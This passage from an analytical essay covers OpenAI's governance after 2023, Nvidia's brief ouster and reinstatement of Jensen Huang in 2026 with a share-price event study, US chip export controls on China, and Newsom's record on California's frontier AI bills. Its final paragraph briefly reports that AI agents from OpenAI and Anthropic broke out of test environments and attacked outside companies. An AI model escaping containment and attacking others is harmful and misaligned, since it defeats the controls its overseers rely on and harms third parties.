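It is hard to know how much of this followed from the crisis. Some safety researchers were already unhappy, and a company growing as fast as OpenAI would have lost some of them anyway. But Sutskever's break with Altman removed the most senior person responsible for safety research, and a board that had just restored Altman was unlikely to dismiss him over the departures.

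Formal checks on OpenAI's leadership remained, but they changed. The company created a safety committee of directors in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee with the authority to delay a release. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. It can therefore still formally bring about the chief executive's dismissal, but anybody considering that would know that Altman was reinstated within days of being fired in 2023.

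### Huang's 11 days

Huang had no more legal protection than Altman. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Sinks 8% to $159 After Jensen Huang Resigns* pointed out that the board could remove him at any time, because he owned about 3.5% of Nvidia and no shares with extra votes. He resigned on 12 November 2026 over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. US officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. The allegations against her remain unproven, as does the suspicion that Megaspeed smuggled restricted chips to China. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang denied giving her confidential information or believing that she was a spy.

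Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and named Harvey Jones, a longtime director, as its first board chair. On 17 November Huang announced he would be honoured to return if the board wanted him. By that evening, according to Hanson's *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*, Jones had told analysts that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". The directors unanimously reversed that decision on 23 November.

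The Korea Times' *'A handshake with Jensen'* (2026) describes a campaign for Huang's return that began within hours of his resignation. Two fund managers whose firms held billions of dollars of Nvidia stock wrote to the board on 14 November, asking it to keep the possibility of his return open. Elon Musk and other technology executives signed a public letter demanding his reinstatement pending an independent investigation. Its organisers counted more than 200,000 names, including thousands of people who said they worked for Nvidia. But there were no reports of employees threatening to resign en masse, as they had at OpenAI, and five days of campaigning did not stop the board from refusing Huang's offer.

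After the refusal, Nvidia's shares fell steeply. The Standard reported that President Trump argued for Huang's return at a press conference on Friday 20 November and sent senior officials to persuade the directors over the weekend. Times Leader's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* cites an anonymous source who said Vice President Vance, who once worked in Silicon Valley, acted as the emissary. Trump told CNBC, "I convinced them."

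Trump likes to take credit, and Huang has denied that the president pressured the board. Huang has a reason to deny it, since he would rather owe his job to the directors' judgement than to a politician. NVIDIA's announcement supports part of Trump's account. In it, the directors said that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. A board facing several investigations could hardly have become confident of that on its own.

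The falling share price probably mattered as well. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Trump said it made the directors easier to convince and acknowledged that the market's losses had probably affected his own thinking. The fall may therefore have influenced the board both directly and through the president. Private messages might show which influence was stronger, but Huang told Congress that he had regularly deleted his correspondence on messaging apps, including with Trump. He promised to keep it from then on.

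A president can help remove a chief executive as well as restore one. In 2025 Trump called for the resignation of Lip-Bu Tan, the head of the chipmaker Intel, then changed his mind after meeting him. Weeks later the government took a 10% stake in the company. The decisive outsiders at OpenAI were a company with jobs to offer and the employees who could take them, while at Nvidia the decisive outsider was probably a government that could choose whether to prosecute the company.

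### What the shares were worth with him back

OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in 2023, but Nvidia's price allows an event study of Huang's return.

| Date in 2026 | News | Nvidia share price |
|---|---|---|
| October | Record high | $239.24 |
| 11 November | Last close before the resignation became public | $173.73 |
| 12 November | Resignation | About $159.50 in morning trading |
| 20 November | Trump argues for Huang's return | $125.53 |
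| 23 November | Reinstatement | $165.05 |

The closing prices on 20 and 23 November, from NextShark's *Nvidia stock closes up 31%, its best day since 2003*, show a rise of 31.5% in one trading day. Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion before the rise, so each percentage point added about $30 billion. Other shares rose too, so the abnormal return depends on which benchmark's return is subtracted. The table uses the index movements in CNA's *Wall Street jumps back as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO*.

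| Benchmark on 23 November | Its rise | Nvidia's rise beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, large US companies | 4.7% | 26.8 points |
| Nasdaq Composite | 6.5% | 25.0 points |
| S&P 500 technology sector | 9.0% | 22.5 points |
| Twice the rise of the S&P 500 | 9.5% | 22.0 points |
| Semiconductor index | 14.0% | 17.5 points |

The row that doubles the S&P 500's rise assumes, for illustration, that Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the market. On these figures, Nvidia's value rose by between about $525 billion and $800 billion more than the rise in other shares would explain. The gain was too large to be plausibly explained by chance, since Nvidia had not risen so much in a day since 2003.

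Subtracting an index also removes some of Huang's own effect, because Nvidia is part of the index. UA.News' *S&P 500 recoups about $3 trillion after Nvidia chief's return* implies that the companies in the S&P 500 were worth about $62 trillion on the Friday, so Nvidia made up just under 5% of the index. Its rise accounted for about 1.5 percentage points of the index's 4.7% gain, and the other companies rose by about 3.4% on average. Nvidia's abnormal return relative to those companies was about 28 percentage points. Huang may also have caused some of their 3.4% rise, if investors thought his return would rescue Nvidia's customers and suppliers.

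The price also reflected several things besides his ability:

- Trump said he had assured the board that his administration wouldn't punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws if it rehired Huang, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang*. Some of the gain may have been the value of that promise, which any chief executive would have been glad to have.
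- The investigations stayed open and probably held the price down. They included a criminal inquiry by the Justice Department into Megaspeed, one by the Securities and Exchange Commission into Nvidia, several in Congress and one by Nvidia's own board.
- Kress had been willing to reconsider some of Nvidia's financing of start-ups and data centres, as Chittum (2026), in *A selloff, a POTUS, or a recession*, noted. Huang's return made that less likely.
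- Oil prices also fell sharply that Monday, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026), which may have lifted the rest of the market.
- Trump had made his case on the Friday. If investors already saw a one-in-four chance of Huang's return, Monday's rise captured only three quarters of the difference they thought he made.

Nvidia's shares lost about $14 on the morning Huang resigned and gained almost $40 on the day he returned. If only his departure and return had moved the price, the fall and the rise should have been about the same size. Investors had partly expected him to go, so the price already reflected some of his departure before 12 November. But the shares fell much further the following week, losing 23%, when other AI companies' shares were falling too. The memory-chip maker Micron lost nearly 24% that week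 without any change of chief executive. On the Monday Micron rose by 19%.

Micron's movements have two possible explanations. Huang may matter so much to the AI industry that his absence hurt its suppliers as well, or investors may have been frightened by the industry's debts and used his return as an excuse to buy. The second explanation fits what happened before the scandal. Nvidia had already fallen 27% from its record when Huang resigned, partly because of doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. His return did not remove those doubts. *Nvidia Aktie*, a German market report, puts the shares at $149.30 two trading days later, which would mean they had lost about 40% of Monday's gain. The report gets the weekdays of two hearings wrong, so this figure may be unreliable.

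Investors seem to have thought Huang was worth several hundred billion dollars to Nvidia's owners in that week's conditions, which included an anxious market, a president who had taken his side, and no apparent successor. The estimate is weak evidence of what he would be worth in a calm year with a well-prepared deputy.

### Value to owners and influence on AI

These sums measure only Huang's value to Nvidia's owners, and he can add to their profits without changing AI much. When he resigned, shares in Nvidia's rivals AMD and Broadcom rose by a few per cent, apparently because investors expected customers to buy more from them. If a laboratory buys the same amount of computing power from AMD instead of Nvidia, Nvidia's owners lose money but the laboratory trains much the same model.

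A loss for Nvidia could even speed up AI development. A laboratory with $10 billion to spend on chips could buy 250,000 at $40,000 each. If a weaker chief executive had to cut the price to $36,000, the laboratory could buy about 278,000, giving it 11% more computing power, while Nvidia would earn less on each chip. If the weaker chief executive instead mismanaged production and delivered fewer chips, AI development would slow down. Either change could lower Nvidia's share price by the same amount.

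Nvidia's business barely changed while Huang was away. Kress raised the growth forecast for the following financial year from 70% to 75% and called it "business as usual", according to Gulf News' *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief*. That is weak evidence that Huang is replaceable, because the orders and designs dated from his time as chief executive. Michael Feldman, a fund manager quoted in The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), said that Nvidia's plans for the next several years were largely visible and that the risk lay in carrying them out. Huang coordinates a very complicated supply chain, and poor coordination would slow deliveries long before it affected any design.

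He probably has more influence through the companies Nvidia finances. Nvidia has bought stakes in start-ups and cloud providers that buy its chips, and has guaranteed some of their data-centre deals. Financial Express' *Jensen Huang Resignation LIVE* estimates its obligations to other firms at about $400 billion. Musk claimed that many of the deals were handshake agreements with Huang, with no written contract. Musk was campaigning for Huang at the time, and nobody outside the companies can check how many such agreements exist. If he was even partly right, a successor who ended those deals would have slowed construction of some data centres, perhaps by a year or more for the weakest borrowers. The largest technology firms could have kept building with their own money.

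Petrone (2026) concludes in *Jensen Huang was gone for 11 days. That was Nvidia's succession test* that "a CEO nobody can replace is a CEO nobody can refuse". The directors never found out whether anyone could replace Huang, because they took him back before choosing a permanent successor. Berry and Fowler's finding that ordinary chief executives make little measurable difference doesn't settle the question either, since few of them hold so much of an industry together. The directors did learn the consequences of refusing Huang while investors and the president wanted him back, and they will remember them the next time they disagree with him.

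The scandal may have lasting effects. Nvidia kept Jones as chair, created a board committee on national security and export controls, and began looking for a chief compliance officer. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, though he denied that the company had knowingly taken part and said it had found no proof against Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported bipartisan support for bills to tighten controls on chip exports. Those controls affect which countries can train the best models. Huang has long pressed for access to the Chinese market, and if he gets it, the sales would raise Nvidia's share price whether or not they caused the United States to lose its lead.

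## Presidents: US limits on chip exports to China

Export controls on chips, which Jensen Huang spent years trying to loosen, probably give the US government more influence over AI abroad than any other policy. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes tens of thousands of advanced chips working together. Training methods spread when researchers publish papers or change jobs, but chips are physical goods that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Nearly every step uses American technology, so US law can require a licence even for chips made abroad. A president can therefore deny computing power to a Chinese laboratory without a new law from Congress.

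### What the first controls restricted

On 7 October 2022, under President Joe Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences, which it would normally refuse, for sales of the fastest AI chips to China. It also restricted sales of the tools for making advanced chips and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. The chip limits covered Nvidia's A100, then the usual choice for training large models, and the newer H100.

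A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded one limit on calculating speed and another on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test that Nvidia had designed around, and relied mainly on a chip's *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

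An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the new limit of 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of only about 2,400. It was poor for training models, but its fast memory made it good at running them.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had announced the aim three weeks before the 2022 controls. He said the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead and wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan worked on the policy at the National Security Council, while Alan Estevez ran BIS under the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Khan had earlier worked at a Georgetown University research centre, where he studied how the United States and its allies could use their hold on chipmaking. The centre's founder, Jason Matheny, also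 went to work in Biden's White House.

Other officials in their place would have been more likely to tighten controls in some form than to design these particular ones. Donald Trump's first administration had already pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's best machines out of China, and in 2020 it cut the Chinese technology company Huawei off from TSMC. Some further tightening was likely under almost any president. But the earlier measures mostly targeted named companies, and other advisers might have kept adding companies instead of setting a limit for a whole country.

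### Reversals under Trump

| Date | President | Decision | China's access to US chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden | Restricts the A100, the H100 and chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Biden | Restricts the A800 and H800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Biden | Restricts the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter on paper |
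| April 2025 | Trump | Requires a licence for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump | Declines to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Trump | Agrees to license the H20 | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump | Agrees to license the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Trump | Restricts remote use of US chips | Tighter |

The April 2025 decision stopped H20 sales to China, which Nvidia expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion. In July Huang met Trump at the White House, and within days Nvidia said the government had promised it licences. In August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

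The H200 was a much larger concession, because its TPP is the same as the H100's and more than six times the H20's. Trump announced the concession after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), BIS then began judging applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers. On the way to China, the chips had to be independently tested in the United States and were subject to a 25% tariff.

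Huang had lobbied for months before the H200 decision, arguing that shutting American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. In April 2026 he said that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* treats the H200 licences as a sign of his strong personal relationship with Trump. Nvidia also asked to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China, but Trump never agreed.

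### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent time on them in other countries. The 2023 rule covered exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not clearly apply to a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold only computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as a result. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover supplying computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

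A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed most of this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will provide Chinese-owned companies with computing power above a TPP of 12 million. Dividing that by an H200's TPP gives a limit of about 760 chips. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use, and adds licence requirements for chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

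BIS announced the rule three days after Huang resigned, and on 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. His resignation probably did not prompt the rule, which The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls long-awaited, since officials could hardly have written its 132 pages in three days. Whether it led to the halt in shipments is less clear, because Kress gave no reason for the halt. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing agreement between the two governments.

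### Beijing's refusals

The Chinese government had greatly reduced the value of the H200 licences before Nvidia stopped shipping. It had reacted similarly in 2025, when Trump decided to allow sales of the H20. Within weeks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials urged companies to avoid it. In September, the regulator told large technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

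News reports in July 2026 described only small shipments of H200s. By November the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and several large internet firms had each obtained about 10,000 chips, but roughly 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the same Georgetown centre, said China had largely refused deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

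China's government wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors. It seems to have agreed with Huang's argument that American sales would hold back Chinese chipmakers, and to have refused the chips for that reason. Trump's consent alone could not put chips in Chinese data centres, because Xi's government could also block a sale.

### How far behind China is

*The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reports that the United States has about 75% of the world's most advanced AI compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) and China has 15%. It cites the Federal Reserve and the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI found that five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which makes the American figure plausible. China's share is less certain, because counts can easily miss smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

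Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, spoke about the shortage at a private meeting with investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, and a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026) said that Bloomberg had not verified it. But the Chinese newspaper report *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) says that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed its contents. Liang was also angry enough about the leak to pause his next round of fundraising, so the transcript is probably genuine.

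In it, Liang attributes every difference between Chinese and American AI, including differences in talent, to computing resources. He says the largest models in the world use about 800 billion adjustable weights at a time, while the largest Chinese ones use tens of billions. Training a model of the larger size would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips. According to Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 chips from Nvidia's older H series, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that Huawei had set aside 16,000 chips for the company. By Liang's figures, that is 8% of the Huawei chips needed to train a model of the larger size.

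*DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports Liang's estimate that China's AI industry is six to 18 months behind America's. Zhang gives a gap of 12 to 18 months for DeepSeek itself, and says the company used about a twentieth of its American rivals' computing power and hoped to cut the gap to between three and six months. Liang was talking to people whose money could buy more chips, so he had a reason to blame the gap on a shortage of chips rather than on his team.

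His estimate can be checked against the growth of computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country with a fifth of America's compute is ln 5 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 1.35 years behind, or about 16 months, which is within Liang's range. By the same calculation, a company with a twentieth of its rivals' compute is two and a half years behind. DeepSeek's models trail by less than that, so it seems to have made up a year or more through better methods and by learning from the leaders' earlier work.

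Ratings by ordinary users show a smaller gap. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). By the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Percentages of the scores themselves mean little because the scale has no natural zero, although the article describes the gap as less than three percentage points. The two models are close on this measure, but chat preferences are a weak test of difficult research or programming.

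### Whether the controls worked

Complaints from Chinese companies are among the best evidence that the controls worked. Martin Lau, the president of the technology company Tencent, said that the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Lau had a reason to object to the rule, though he also had to avoid alarming his investors. A less visible effect is that Chinese developers use most of their computing power to finish current projects, while companies like OpenAI have plenty left over to explore new designs, according to Lin Junyang in Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

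Chinese laboratories are also behind partly because they have less money. Private investment in AI is 23 times as large in the United States as in China, and Liang said DeepSeek could not afford to train one of the largest models even if it spent all of the 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) it had just raised. Many Chinese laboratories would therefore still be behind if Washington lifted the controls. The effects of the controls and the lack of money are hard to separate, because investors have less reason to pay for a giant data centre if nobody can legally sell it the best chips.

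Critics reply that the controls forced China to build an industry that will eventually do without Nvidia. According to GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«*, Liang said Nvidia was digging its own grave in China. He argued that AI can now write much of the software that once tied developers to Nvidia's chips, and that Huawei's newest systems could replace Nvidia's, though at a higher price. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek has made training on Chinese chips a priority and expected the first deliveries from Huawei in late 2026.

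The controls have created demand for Chinese chips, but the supply is still tiny. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Liang agrees that production is the bottleneck. The limits on chipmaking tools and memory are therefore blocking much of the growth that the limits on chips encouraged. China was trying to make its own advanced chips long before 2022, so the controls cannot be the only reason for its efforts.

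Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. Liang says a laboratory with fixed computing power can train a larger model if its methods waste less. But he also attributes DeepSeek's low costs to its staff's wish to make AI affordable, and says commercial companies have little incentive to pursue efficiency. If he is right, some of the savings depended on an unusual founder and might have come without the controls. American laboratories can also use the methods DeepSeek publishes, and they have more chips.

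Smuggling complicates both arguments. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a Chinese press report that large Chinese firms were buying restricted Nvidia B300 chips directly by June 2026. Liang told investors that DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips", and The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical traces of banned Blackwell chips in leading Chinese models. Access to restricted chips makes the controls less effective than the rules suggest. It also weakens the argument that scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient, since the developers of some of the most impressive Chinese models may have used better hardware than they could legally buy.

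### Leadership and speed

The controls have probably affected which country leads AI much more than how fast AI develops. As long as customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, Nvidia can sell the chips barred from China to other buyers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule would reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, but Kress expected no loss because other buyers were waiting. *Trump Orders Nvidia Board to Reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO*, an opinion piece republished by HeadTopics, predicts that American companies will take over the capacity that Chinese companies had been renting in Southeast Asia.

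The world's AI compute more than tripled each year while the controls were in force. It probably would not have grown faster without them, because factories were already struggling to meet demand. Moving chips from Chinese laboratories to American ones might slightly speed up the most advanced work, or it might slow that work if American companies feel less pressure from rivals close behind them. The net effect on speed is probably small and could be positive or negative.

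The effect on safety work is also uncertain. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), people from China's AI industry, who want the controls lifted, say the shortage leaves laboratories with less computing power for testing and evaluation. According to the same report, leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of advanced AI never came up in Liang's nearly four-hour meeting, which suggests that more chips alone would not produce much more safety work.

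### How much depended on the president

Both administrations kept the restrictions on chipmaking tools and on Nvidia's newest chips. Trump began restricting tools in his first term, Biden extended the restrictions, and Trump largely left them in place when he returned to office. That continuity suggests another president would have done much the same. The tool restrictions have also lasted longest, and they are the main reason Huawei makes so few chips.

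The H200 licences depended much more on Trump himself. Members of Congress from both parties were worried about China's access to advanced chips, and under Biden's rules BIS would refuse such sales by default. Kamala Harris, whom Trump defeated in 2024, would probably have kept that default, as would many Republicans. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Washington held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. That restraint fits Trump's wish for a deal with Xi, though another president might have made the same choice.

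Even under Trump, more than one person shaped the policy. In its announcement of the remote-access rule, BIS (2026) made the unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the agencies were split over whether to issue it. Jones and Olken found that leaders of democracies made no measurable difference to economic growth, but a president, or officials acting in the president's name, can use export licensing powers largely without Congress.

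The H200 decision changed American policy far more than it changed China's position. China has 15% of the world's compute, equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s. If all ten approved companies had received 10,000 H200s each, China's compute would have increased by about 4%, or 12 days of growth at the global rate. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have added 23%, or about two months of growth.

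| H200s entering China | Addition to China's compute | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (ten companies with 10,000 each) | 4% | 12 days |
| 600,000 (the chips waiting in Hong Kong) | 23% | 2 months |

These figures are rough, and they understate how much the chips could help a single laboratory, since 10,000 H200s would have increased DeepSeek's supply by half. They also cover only the chips Trump allowed. He refused to license large numbers of Blackwell chips, which could have narrowed the gap much further if Beijing had let them in.

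## A governor: Newsom and California's frontier AI bills

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), an AI safety bill that both houses of the state legislature had passed. He signed a weaker law, SB 53, a year later, and in 2026 he commissioned proposals that would restore much of what he had rejected. Comparing the texts shows which duties AI companies avoided because of the veto, but how the companies would have behaved under those duties is a matter of judgement.

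### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to have protections against theft, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

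The state attorney general could sue a company for damages. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The shutdown duty, nicknamed the "kill switch", covered only copies that the developer controlled, so a company that had published a model for anyone to download would not have had to recall it.

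### Supporters and opponents

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator whose San Francisco district is home to the best-known AI companies, wrote SB 1047. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

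Elon Musk, the Screen Actors Guild and whistleblowers from AI companies supported the bill, as did 59% of California voters in one poll, according to San Jose Inside's *Newsom Vetoes California's Bold Bid to Regulate AI*. Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Fei-Fei Li, the creator of ImageNet. Members of Newsom's own party also opposed it, including former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, Representative Ro Khanna and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, as The San Francisco Standard's *Gov. Newsom vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024) reported. In all, eight members of California's congressional delegation lobbied against the bill or publicly opposed it.

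The legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto with two-thirds of each house, which meant 27 votes in the Senate, according to a list of vetoed bills from the California State Senate (2024), and 54 in the 80-member Assembly. The bill had passed the Senate by 30 votes to 9 and the Assembly by 48 to 16, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Wiener therefore had enough support in the Senate but was six votes short in the Assembly. Those six members would have had to defy a governor whom most of them would normally support, so in practice the decision was Newsom's.

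### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, so it would have applied strict standards to a large model even when it did something basic. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and worried about curtailing innovation. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

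His objection to the threshold does not fit his decision to sign SB 53. That law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which leaves out still more of the small models he had worried about. If the threshold had decided his 2024 veto, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. In process tracing, this explanation comes close to failing a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain viable. Newsom could answer that a crude threshold is good enough for a law about disclosure but not for one that exposes companies to damages. That would mean his real objection was to how much the 2024 bill demanded.

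Industry pressure is the obvious alternative explanation for the veto. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes an intense lobbying campaign against SB 1047, and Newsom began his veto message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The following year, he vetoed a bill to restrict children's use of companion chatbots after another industry campaign, in which technology companies threatened to leave the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025). The public record doesn't show whether lobbyists convinced Newsom or he gave in to pressure.

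### The expert group and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose workable rules. Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, the report found that AI had advanced rapidly since the veto and warned that the opportunity to set up effective rules might not last. Li's earlier opposition to SB 1047 makes the warning more persuasive, because she had no past exaggeration of the danger to defend.

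Wiener's next bill, SB 53, cited the group's work. Encode and Economic Security California Action again sponsored the bill, this time with the Secure AI Project. An early version required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener and his colleagues removed the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The bill passed the Senate by 29 votes to 8 and the Assembly by 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

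| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | No release if the risk is unreasonable; damages, and penalties of up to 10% or 30% of training compute costs | Civil penalties for breaking rules on transparency and reporting |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None required; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training begins | Not required |
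| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours, even if nobody has yet been harmed | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; mostly limited to actual harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Protects employees but not contractors |

SB 53 is not weaker in every respect. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. California's general whistleblower law had protected only reports of violations, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

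### Newsom returns to audits and shutdowns

Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state approve expert auditors of AI systems. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a register of auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone not on it from checking compliance with state AI law. Neither law makes an AI company hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A company that chooses an audit may be able to use it in its defence if sued over harm done by a model. OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This was a much smaller concession than supporting SB 1047 would have been, because OpenAI remained free to refuse an audit.

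Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up the two laws and recommend stronger ones. The order covered the kill switch and outside evaluators, both of which he had vetoed in 2024. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of position to public alarm.

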